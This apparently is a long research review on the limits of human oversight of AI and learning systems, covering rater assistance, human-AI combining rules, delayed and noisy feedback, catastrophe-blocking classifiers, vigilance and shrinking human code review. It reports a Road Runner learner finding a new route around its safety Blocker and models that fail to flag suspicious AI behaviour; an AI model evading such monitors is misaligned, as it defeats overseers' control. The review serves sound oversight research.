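One question from the experiment of Shi and colleagues shows how a plausible reason can mislead raters. They had to say which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Both replies made the same four points about the harmful effects of music, but one ended by asking about a film the user had watched. The user had preferred that reply, and all three unaided raters chose it. With either kind of help, all three raters chose the other reply after the assistant criticised the mention of a film as irrelevant. Neither the raters nor the assistants could see the earlier conversation, where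 the film may well have come up.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because different people took part in each condition and the records do not show that the experimenters assigned them at random. The assistants also had no web search, while the models they were compared with had it on two of the datasets. On one of those two, a set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 26 points with the candidate answers. But accuracy also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% and 84.9%, in judging unsafe household plans, where search probably matters little.

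Xu and colleagues found a similar imbalance on questions where GPT-5-mini had little confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But accuracy rose 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Dividing questions into parts did not produce this imbalance, but it did not help with detecting deception. The model would split a suspicious conversation into questions about its topic, such as gardening, and never include one about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

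### Why fact-checking worked

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, got a clearer gain by routing first and choosing the help carefully. The task was to fact-check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed with that answer. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided people.

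The router gave people the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, on which the fact-checker's confidence was 0.62 or lower. People were right on 71.3% of these and the fact-checker on 60.5%, a difference of 10.8 points. Using people's answers for these sentences therefore raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points (10.8 × 280/1,918), to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help for raters on the difficult sentences. Unaided raters were right 71.3% of the time when the machine's verdict was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Raters who saw the machine's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence, not the verdict, scored 79.3% when the verdict was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. Only this kind of help improved overall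 accuracy. With a majority vote of raters who had the evidence, the whole system reached 91.3%.

Part of that last improvement may come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individual unaided raters scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% at the start, and routing to unaided raters gave 90.3%. By then the evidence made no significant difference, and raters did worse when shown the machine's full reasoning, verdict and confidence than when shown nothing. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which slightly inflates the result.

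| | Machine alone | Unaided people | Routing between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, fact-checking | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, mixed tasks | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, held-out oversight tasks with Sonnet | 67.0% | 64.6% | 68.0% |

The gap between people and the machine does not explain these results by itself. People were 2.4 points behind Sonnet on the oversight tasks and 7.1 points behind in fact-checking, yet routing helped less on the oversight tasks.

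A likelier explanation is that low confidence consistently meant a person would probably do better in the fact-checking task, but not across a mixture of tasks. When Sonnet's five answers to a question were divided, people won 33 of the disagreements about culture and Sonnet won 17. On a set of reasoning puzzles, Sonnet won 17 and people won 11. A rule that sends every uncertain question to a person therefore helps with the culture questions but hurts with the puzzles.

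The help also differed in form. A rater can use a quotation from a web page even if the machine drew the wrong conclusion from it, but may accept a wrong answer if it comes with a persuasive reason. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time in the fact-checking method, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### The record from 2020 to 2023

In most earlier experiments, people received a machine's advice and made the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations so that experiments with different scoring systems can be compared. On average, the pair did better than the person alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The advice usually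 helped the person, but in many cases using the machine by itself would have worked better.

The average hides a sharp division. Where people were better than the machine, the pair beat both, with g = 0.46. Where the machine was better, the pair fell short of it, with g = −0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments, with the same design and an equally accurate machine, illustrate this:

| Task | Machine alone | Person alone | Pair |
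|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. Someone who knows birds, for example, can recognise a poor suggestion, while people who cannot spot a fake review have little basis for overruling a machine that can, and will sometimes reject its correct answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites other evidence that people discount correct advice from AI.

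Results also depended on the kind of task. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27) and better on open-ended work such as writing or making images (g = 0.19). The gain on open-ended work rests on only 34 results and could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Explanations and confidence scores from the machine made no reliable difference on average.

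These experiments may underestimate what people could learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same papers. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never learned the right answers. They therefore couldn't find out when the machine tended to fail, because they lacked the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition.

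Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out the right answers. The average effect was 0.12 in those conditions and −0.17 in the rest. The difference was larger when the machine explained its advice, at 0.30 with this feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help mainly when people can check over time whether the good-sounding ones go with right answers.

Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative. The true effects behind the two positive averages could both be zero, the figure for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 results, and no experiment in the collection compared groups that differed only in whether they received feedback. Feedback is also hard to provide in some of the jobs where people most want a human check, such as watching for deceptive messages, because an overseer who misses one may never find out.

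### No rule for combining opinions is always safe

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that almost any rule for combining a person's predictions with a machine's will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two. This includes the natural rule of trusting whichever is more confident. The result holds even when both are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases to which each gives a probability of 80%, 80% turn out as predicted.

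An inspection of 20 connectors shows how. A person and a machine each estimate the chance that a connector is faulty:

| Connectors | Machine's estimate | Person's estimate | Actually faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 80% | 12 |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 2 |

The person and the machine are both calibrated. The machine gives an estimate of 80% for 15 connectors, of which 12 are faulty, and 40% for five, of which two are faulty. The same is true of the person. If each calls a connector faulty when the estimate is above 50%, each gets 15 of the 20 right. They disagree on six connectors, all of which are sound. An estimate of 40% means 60% confidence that the connector is sound, so whoever estimates 80% is more confident. Trusting the more confident party therefore means calling all six faulty, and the combined rule gets only 12 of the 20 right. Averaging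 the two estimates gives the same result.

The machine's 80% estimate is accurate over all the connectors it applies to, but it is badly wrong for those on which the person disagrees, and checking its calibration would not reveal this. Someone with records of both sets of estimates could see the pattern and call a connector faulty exactly when the two agree, which gets all 20 right. The example is extreme, but it shows why knowing how their errors are related is more useful than having a good confidence score from each.

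The theorem covers yes-or-no questions and any fixed rule that uses only the two probabilities. A rule that is never worse than the weaker party must in effect always follow the same party. The only exception is to let one party decide unless the other is completely certain. Peng and colleagues give the example of tennis officials who hand over line calls when the machine is certain. Certainty here means a probability of exactly 0 or 1 that always proves correct. Being 95% sure is not enough, because the remaining 5% might be the very cases where the other party disagrees.

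Combining opinions successfully therefore requires something beyond calibration, such as knowing that the two parties' mistakes are independent or having records of how both did on similar cases. This does not mean that combining opinions usually fails. A person can also look at the case itself instead of weighing two numbers, and the conditions for success that Campagner and colleagues derive allow for this. For example, someone who sees that the cable has caught behind the bench knows why the machine's estimate is wrong this time.

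Often people know something about the overlap but not how good the machine is. A scientist can easily ask a language model to predict the results of a hundred experiments, but running the experiments to check is expensive. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a person can be sure of gaining. Let δ be the least covariance between the machine's predictions and the truth that the scientist is willing to assume, and γ the greatest covariance that the two sets of errors might have. In their basic model, where errors follow a bell curve, some fixed way of adding the machine's prediction is guaranteed to help only if

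γ < δ × (the share of the variation in the person's own predictions that is noise).

If δ is 0.5 and 40% of the variation is noise, γ must be below 0.2. A better forecaster has less noise, so it can tolerate less overlap. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the guarantee holds for any positive δ. Byun and Wilder found in data from forecasting and social science that the errors of people and language models went in the same direction. Telling a model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the overlap but did not consistently remove it.

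### Letting the machine narrow the choice

In all these arrangements, someone or something must decide whose answer to use. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) avoids that decision. The machine removes the options it rates as poor, and the person must choose from the rest.

They tested this in a game about fighting a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. At each step the player puts out one burning square, and the fire may then spread from the others. The player loses a point for each square that catches fire. The machine is an RL agent that has learned a value for putting out each burning square. The system rescales these values so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0, then offers the player every square whose value is within ε of the best.

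Suppose four squares are burning, with rescaled values of 1, 0.95, 0.70 and 0. With ε = 0.1, the player can choose only between the first two. With ε = 0 the machine in effect plays alone, and with ε = 1 the player can choose any of the four. The player has more options when several squares have values close to the best, and may have no choice when one is clearly best. The system also adds a small random boost to every value except the best, so that the options change gradually as ε changes.

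Nobody knows the best ε in advance, so Straitouri and colleagues use an algorithm that tries values across the whole range, drops the parts that give poor results and searches more finely in those that remain. Since ε = 0 and ε = 1 are both available, the best setting should do at least as well as either party alone, given enough games to find it.

In all, 1,600 people played 16,000 games. At the best setting, with ε around 0.1, players' average reward was 29.65% better than that of people playing freely and 2.31% better than the machine's. The machine was far stronger than unaided players, and in the earlier experiments pairs with such a gap usually did worse than the machine alone. Here the players did not have to recognise when the machine was right, because they could not choose an option it rated much lower than the one it rated highest.

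The gain over the machine was small, and it comes from one simple game with a definite score and thousands of trials for tuning. The method also uses the same ε in every situation, which could be a serious fault when the person has information the machine lacks. A doctor may learn from talking to a patient that the usual treatment is unsuitable, but the machine may have already removed the alternative. A larger ε would restore it, but in the game, players who were free to choose any action did much worse than those whose choices the machine limited.

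## Slow operators

In the forest-fire game, the fire spread only after the player had chosen a square, but a robot arm keeps moving while its operator thinks. This can cause three problems. The learner may link late feedback to the wrong action, so it has to infer which action the operator meant. A late rescue may fail to prevent an accident, so someone or something has to recognise the danger sooner. Even an operator who reacts instantly can judge only a small fraction of a machine's steps, so each judgement has to guide many steps, or a program has to do the judging instead.

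### Finding the action the operator meant

People typically give feedback 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event that prompted it, according to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017). The plug robot takes ten actions a second, so it takes two to eight actions before the feedback arrives. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so the same delay spans 6 to 24 actions.

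Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which earlier action caused a result. TAMER, the method that predicts a trainer's approval, can spread each button press evenly over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier. For the plug robot, that means about six actions. If the operator presses "bad" because the plug tilted, the tilt gets a sixth of the blame and five harmless movements get the rest. Repetition usually corrects this. A gentle nudge may come before a tilt on one attempt and before a clean insertion on the next, so its marks average out, while the tilt is blamed every time. But if the same nudge comes before every tilt, TAMER cannot separate the two from the button presses alone.

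COACH, introduced by MacGlashan and colleagues, treats each press as if it came six actions earlier, or about 0.2 seconds, and then reduces its effect by 5% for each action further back. An action 0.8 seconds before the press still gets about 40% of the full effect. For an especially large reward, the effect fades by only 0.01% per action, so a movement made half a minute earlier keeps 91% of it. The trainer used this large reward to teach the robot to drive to a cylinder. The trainer first taught it to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and rewarded the whole journey at once. TAMER failed to learn this behaviour because it could not reward such a long stretch. COACH learned all five behaviours in the experiment in under two minutes each, although the trainer was one of the researchers and knew the method well.

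All these corrections need an estimate of the delay, and *GUIDE* (2024) notes that studies have reported inconsistent values. To address this, it has the trainer rate the learner continuously by hovering a mouse pointer over a window. The system assumes that the ratings always lag by the same amount, which is reasonable as long as the trainer's attention doesn't wander.

Brain signals might shorten the delay. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes a pattern that scalp electrodes can detect when someone notices an error, with a negative peak after 80 to 300 milliseconds and a positive one after 200 to 500. The person doesn't have to press a button, but a program has to find the pattern among the brain's other activity. If an agent takes ten actions a second, the signal could still be up to five actions late.

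A delay does less harm when the right action changes slowly. Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm that acted every 30 milliseconds but followed a movement lasting 24 seconds. They spread the feedback from each press over the steps that followed, reasoning that neighbouring steps probably deserved similar feedback. The same rule would be a poor choice for a plug that tilts and jams within half a second.

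### One step late

Feedback that arrives even one step late can be useless if the learner doesn't account for the delay. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) trained a learner to cross a small maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.01 per step. A program simulated the operator, giving +1 for each move that reduced the distance to the goal and −1 for any other move. Its feedback was immediate 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. The program also failed to respond to some moves, and in one experiment it stopped giving feedback altogether after 30 attempts.

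The simplest way to use this feedback is to add it to the task reward whenever it arrives. This sped up learning when there was no delay, but with the delay, the learner did about as well as one that received no feedback. Seven in ten marks landed on a later move than the one they described, so a step away from the goal could receive the praise meant for the step before it.

DQN-TAMER keeps the two kinds of information apart. One network, Q, estimates future task reward, and another, H, estimates the operator's approval. The learner chooses the action with the highest value of

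α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a),

where the two weights set how much each estimate counts. Each mark trains H on the last few moves together, much as in TAMER. The weight on approval, α_h, starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.01% per step, so it is about 0.37 after 10,000 steps. Approval therefore guides the early exploration, and a misplaced mark never enters the estimate of task reward.

DQN-TAMER outperformed the alternatives when feedback was delayed, even though it assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely. It also performed best when the operator left, because it could continue to learn from the task reward, while a learner that relied on approval alone stopped improving. The same was true in a harder game in which a taxi had to pick up and deliver a passenger.

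The simulated operator was easier to learn from than a person would be, because it was never more than two steps late and always applied the same rule. Arakawa and colleagues did train a small robot car from a real person's facial expressions, though the software misread about 15% of them. They report that the car learned to navigate a maze, but this demonstration had no comparison group.

### Late takeovers

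A learner that copies late takeovers may never learn to avoid the situations that prompt them, like the car that learned to brake at the last moment. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid robot. An expert program took over when the total of the learner's recent errors exceeded a set threshold, so a higher threshold meant a later takeover. With equal amounts of expert data, the average reward was 4,165 after short delays, 3,714 after medium ones and 3,343 after long ones. Runs ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

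People supervising simulated cars sometimes intervened late without being told to. Some didn't react in time, while others saw the car drifting and waited to see whether it would recover. Zhu and colleagues asked operators to grade each intervention afterwards, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a car that had already crashed or could no longer be saved. People generally know whether they almost intervened too late, even though they are often bad at estimating exact numbers.

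The system learns a cost for each action from these grades, using the same formula that turns comparisons of clips into a reward. If even a distracted operator grabbed the wheel, the driving must have been worse than anything an alert operator allowed. The policy then learns to copy the operator's corrections and to avoid high-cost actions in states where the operator gave no example.

On a busy highway, 34% of runs ended in a crash or some other serious driving error, compared with 85% when the learner only copied corrections. Part of this gain came from extra driving that nobody supervised, and without it the figure was 50%. The improvement was smaller at a roundabout, from 36% to 24%, and at an intersection, from 45% to 40%. An older method, which assumed that the driving long before a takeover was good, failed in every highway run. With a slow operator, some of that driving was already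 bad. (Operators also vary in when they choose to step in, which is a problem of inconsistency.)

### Trial without error

Learning better from late corrections does not help when even one accident is unacceptable. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train a learner without it making a single forbidden move. They used three Atari games and decided themselves what to forbid.

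| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No occurrences |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | No occurrences |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

For the first 4.5 hours, a human operator watched every frame, with the game slowed down. Whenever the learner was about to do something forbidden, the operator blocked the action and the learner received a penalty. The system recorded every state and action, and whether the operator had blocked the action.

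The researchers then paused the game and trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, to reproduce the operator's decisions. The Blocker scores each proposed action and blocks those that score above a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a safe move, so a user can start with a very low threshold and raise it only as far as the learner needs to learn the game. The Blocker then replaced the operator, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

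Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Blocker prevented all of them in Pong and Space Invaders, and the learner still played well. In Road Runner, the Blocker cut the death rate fiftyfold to 0.0001 deaths per frame, which is still 100 deaths in a million frames.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether large penalties could teach the learner to avoid catastrophes without a Blocker, and the catastrophes became rarer but never stopped. In Pong, the probability of a forbidden action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3, even after the learner had mastered the game. The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns new things. A learner that avoids the danger no longer receives the penalties that taught it to do so. When the researchers froze the trained network and removed the randomness from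 its choices, it no longer attempted any forbidden moves.

The Pong Blocker also worked with learners it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. But an early Road Runner Blocker failed. In that game, dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level and earn more points. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to catch it. The Blocker presumably failed to block this because the position looked unlike the others. The death rate rose almost to the level of a learner with no oversight.

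The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames. Retraining the Blocker on the corrected labels reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A few human errors had caused many deaths because the Blocker applied what it learned from them to millions of frames.

### When the last moment is too late

All the forbidden outcomes in these games were locally avoidable, meaning that a different action just before the catastrophe would have prevented it. A Pong paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can move up, for example. The operator only has to recognise the danger and needs no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

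*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows the difference with a puck that must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In one version the brakes can stop the puck in a single step, while in the other they take 13 steps to stop it from full speed. Blocking dangerous actions at the last moment worked with the strong brakes but failed with the weak ones, because by then no action could stop the puck in time.

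To fix this, their system learns a model of how the puck moves, uses it to predict the next several steps, and checks the predicted states with a classifier trained on human labels. If any of them looks dangerous, a planning program chooses a safer action now. This brought catastrophes close to zero in both versions. The operator labelled only the forbidden area and didn't have to judge how early to brake. The method requires a sufficiently accurate model, and someone has to know roughly how far ahead it should predict.

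Slowing everything down would give the operator more time, but this is easy only when software controls the speed, and software can't slow a falling object. In HIL-SERL's two fastest tasks, flipping an object in a pan and whipping out a Jenga block, a slower arm might have failed. Even where slowing is possible, it can make training impractically long. At the 0.8 seconds per frame that the Pong operator needed, 100 million frames would take two and a half years.

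### The cost of watching every step

The total labour is easy to calculate:

labour = time per judgement × number of judgements.

Saunders and colleagues assume a person needs at least 0.1 seconds to judge one observation. At that speed, judging 100 million steps would take 10 million seconds, which is about 116 days without a break or 347 eight-hour working days.

A Blocker can take over once it has seen enough examples, but catastrophes may be rare among the frames the person has to watch. The formula then becomes

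labour = time per judgement × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, the operator took 0.8 seconds per observation and saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 observations. The operator needed to see 120 attempted catastrophes, which comes to about 4.4 hours of work.

Once the Pong learner learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 showed an attempted catastrophe. If it had started out that safe, collecting 120 examples of such attempts would have taken about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can die by walking off a ledge. Learners of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and they estimated that watching that many frames would take a person at least a year.

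One way to reduce the labour is to produce more examples of danger early on. Xu and colleagues sometimes started their learner next to an obstacle and withheld the penalty for hitting it, so that it kept making the mistake the operator had to label. Repeated collisions are fine in a simulation, but on a real arm somebody would have to stop each attempt. The labelling took three to five hours per task, at about 0.1 seconds per label. The operator could also rest while the learner is in familiar, safe situations and be called back when it reaches a new one. The program that decides when to call must then recognise every new danger, which is close to the problem the operator was there to solve. Newer automated interveners take over more of this work.

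Experiments by Christiano and colleagues showed that learning from comparisons does not need such complete coverage. Checking only a sample of steps works much less well for preventing accidents, because the disastrous step may be one that nobody saw.

People give even fewer judgements when they have other duties. In Mathewson and Pilarski's experiment, the 13 participants gave less feedback when they also had to control the robot.

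### Attention over a long watch

An operator's speed changes during a shift, though the calculation so far has treated it as constant. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review about 75 years of experiments in which people watch for rare signals. In laboratory work from 1948 onwards, people missed more signals after the first half hour, and in other experiments their reactions also slowed. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to concentrate had no effect. In one experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both the missed signals and the slowing.

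Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) note in *Advances in vigilance research* that the decline is one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but that researchers still cannot explain it. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop paying attention for a while. The explanation affects which remedy to choose. Telling operators that false alarms are acceptable might help if they have become reluctant to report signals, but not if they are daydreaming.

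Waiting may also slow people down. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 people supervise a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. Changes that required a response came between 8 and 92 seconds apart. People reacted more slowly after longer waits and gave no response on about 10% of trials. The experiment was small and the task artificial, but the same effect could make operators slower to rescue a learner as it improves, because it needs help less often and they wait longer between rescues. Zhu and colleagues expect growing trust in the learner to have a similar effect.

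Some inattention is a choice. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes how people who use AI agents adjust their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the system. Under time pressure, they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the agent had done it, and they often turned their attention elsewhere while the agent worked. This can be sensible when mistakes would do little harm, but only if the person judges the stakes correctly.

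*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long jobs among several people. The older experiments give good reason to expect breaks to help. But none of these measures reduces the total labour, which is still about 2,800 hours for the 100 million judgements.

### The same bottleneck in code review

Software companies now face a similar shortage of human judgement. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague traditionally reads before the change becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of pull requests. By April 2026, output per developer had doubled. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early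 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, roughly a ninefold increase. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. People's capacity for careful review had hardly changed, so they mostly approved the extra work without comment or left it to a machine.

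Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and across the company it fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or many of the lost human reviews may never have caught much, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

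A reversal happens only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it, so the measure can miss security holes, failures in service, and code that becomes harder to maintain over several years. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited spending on AI tools and many new projects.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed them. For contributors who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work was already reviewed less often than other people's in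 early 2024, before such agents were in use.

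## Inconsistent operators

An operator is inconsistent when they respond differently to the same behaviour. Even with more time to read code, a reviewer might approve a change on Monday and reject an identical one on Thursday. One cause is a random slip, such as pressing the wrong button. Another is drift, where the operator's standard changes over weeks for reasons unrelated to the learner. The standard may also rise with the learner's skill, so that an insertion praised on the first day draws a complaint on the tenth. If several people share the job, they may want different things.

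The learner receives contradictory labels in all of these cases, but extra labels reliably cure only random slips. (They also do nothing for errors that repeat in the same direction, which are a separate fault.)

### What a random slip costs

Suppose an operator compares two ways of inserting a plug, and the difference is so slight that a careful operator would prefer the first only 60% of the time. If each vote for the first counts as +1 and each vote for the second as −1, the average vote is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

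Now let the operator press the wrong button with probability ε. A share 1 − ε of the votes still averages 0.2, and the reversed share ε averages −0.2. The overall average is

(1 − ε) × 0.2 − ε × 0.2 = (1 − 2ε) × 0.2.

Slips shrink the signal, but chance still moves the average of n votes by about 1/√n. To be fairly sure that the first way is better, the average should be at least twice that far above zero:

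(1 − 2ε) × 0.2 ≥ 2/√n, which gives n ≥ 100/(1 − 2ε)².

The figure of 100 comes from the 60% preference and would be larger for a preference closer to 50%. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² depends only on the slip rate.

| Share of labels reversed | Labels needed, relative to no slips | Labels needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100 |
| 5% | 1.23 | 123 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 156 |
| 20% | 2.78 | 278 |
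| 30% | 6.25 | 625 |
| 40% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 45% | 100 | 10,000 |

At a 50% error rate the labels contain no information, so no number of them is enough. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance of a random answer, which corresponds to the 5% row because half of random answers are right by luck.

The calculation assumes that slips are independent and equally likely on every pair. It is mainly useful for close comparisons, since a few votes can settle an obvious one. A real system rarely collects hundreds of labels for the same pair, but its reward network pools labels from many similar pairs, which averages out slips in much the same way.

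### Simulated teachers

The damage from slips is hard to measure with real people because nobody knows which of their answers were slips. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replaced the person with simulated teachers, programs that know the true reward and depart from it in chosen ways. One reverses 10% of its answers. Another chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, so it errs more often when two clips are close in reward. A short-sighted teacher gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it, so the first step of a 50-step clip counts for 0.6% as much as the last. Two more answer correctly but may decline to choose. One declares a tie when the clips are nearly equal, and the other skips pairs in which neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour.

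The two leading algorithms of the time learned fairly well from correct answers, ties and skips, but often did badly when answers could be wrong. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, allowing ties and skips worked better than requiring a correct choice on every pair. This may be because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips teaches the network to treat a trivial difference as important.

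*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to higher slip rates. The table compares the paper's method, also called RIME, with PEBBLE, the better of those two algorithms. The walking tasks are scored out of 1,000, and results for the other two are success rates.

| Task | PEBBLE, no slips | PEBBLE, 10% reversed | PEBBLE, 30% reversed | RIME, 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | 877 | 749 | 431 | 741 |
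| Walking on four legs | 620 | – | 125 | 301 |
| Pressing a button | 100% | 93% | 22% | 80% |
| Hammering a nail | 37% | – | 9% | 59% |

Papers in this field often cite *B-Pref* for the claim that performance can suffer badly when 10% of labels are wrong. In these figures, a 10% error rate does moderate damage and a 30% rate ruins performance, even though the tests at 30% allowed at least twice as many labels.

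### Filtering out suspicious answers

Neural networks tend to learn regular patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label that the network considers very improbable early in training is more likely to be a slip. RIME therefore trains on labels to which the network assigns a high enough probability and sets the others aside. If the network gives the operator's answer a probability below one in a thousand, RIME treats it as a slip and reverses the label. The threshold for setting labels aside is more lenient at first, when the network has learned little and new behaviour can make a correct label seem improbable.

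Even with filtering, operators who slip more often need to give more labels. By the formula, doubling the slip rate from 10% to 20% requires 1.8 times as many. With twice as many, RIME scored 894 on two-legged walking and 477 on four-legged walking, close to its 909 and 484 at 10%. At 30%, the formula gives four times as many labels as at 10%, and with only twice as many, RIME scored 741 and 301. In the hammering task, success was 59% at a 30% slip rate with four times as many labels, compared with 47% at 10%. The agreement with the formula is encouraging but rough, because results varied widely between runs and RIME does not simply average its labels.

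A much simpler filter, which drops up to 30% of the labels, starting with those with the largest losses, nearly matched RIME on four-legged walking (295 against 301) and button pressing (74% against 80%). But exactly 30% of the labels in this test were reversed, and a real user would not know that share. Softening every label to allow for errors, a standard precaution, made almost no difference in either *RIME* or *B-Pref*.

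Cheng, Xiong and colleagues also recruited five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. The students disagreed with an expert's reward formula on nearly 40% of pairs, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from only 100 comparisons. If the students had made errors at random, their 100 labels would have been about as useful as four error-free ones, which seems far too few to learn the task. More likely, many of their errors were on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a wrong answer matters little, or the formula was a poor standard for what they were judging.

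Filtering labels with a single network can reinforce that network's mistakes, so *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward networks that start from different random settings. Each network selects the 60% of labels in a batch that best match its own predictions, and the next network trains on them. The system also learns to imitate one to three expert demonstrations. With 40% of labels reversed, it succeeded in up to 90% of attempts at simulated tasks such as pressing a button and opening a drawer. It beat earlier methods by about 40 to 70 percentage points when they had the same demonstrations. The demonstrations are clean data that the label-noise formula does not count, so the result doesn't show that filtering alone can overcome a 40% slip rate.

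All these simulated errors are equally likely on every pair, but real errors tend to cluster on particular kinds of clip. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge that may fail to notice a football when the goal almost hides it, much as a person might. When errors depended on the clip in this way, RIME was not consistently the best method on three simulated robots, and it sometimes did worse than algorithms with no filter. If most labels for a certain kind of clip are wrong, the network learns the wrong pattern, and the correct labels then look surprising.

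### Slips in timing

Operators can also be inconsistent about when they take over the controls. *GAINS* measured this with 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 tasks. Two operators watched every video five times and marked when they would intervene. For both, more than half of the interventions moved by over 10 frames between viewings (a third of a second at 30 frames per second). One operator's timing differed by 20 to 50 frames in 39% of cases and by more than 100 frames (over 3.3 seconds) in another 13%.

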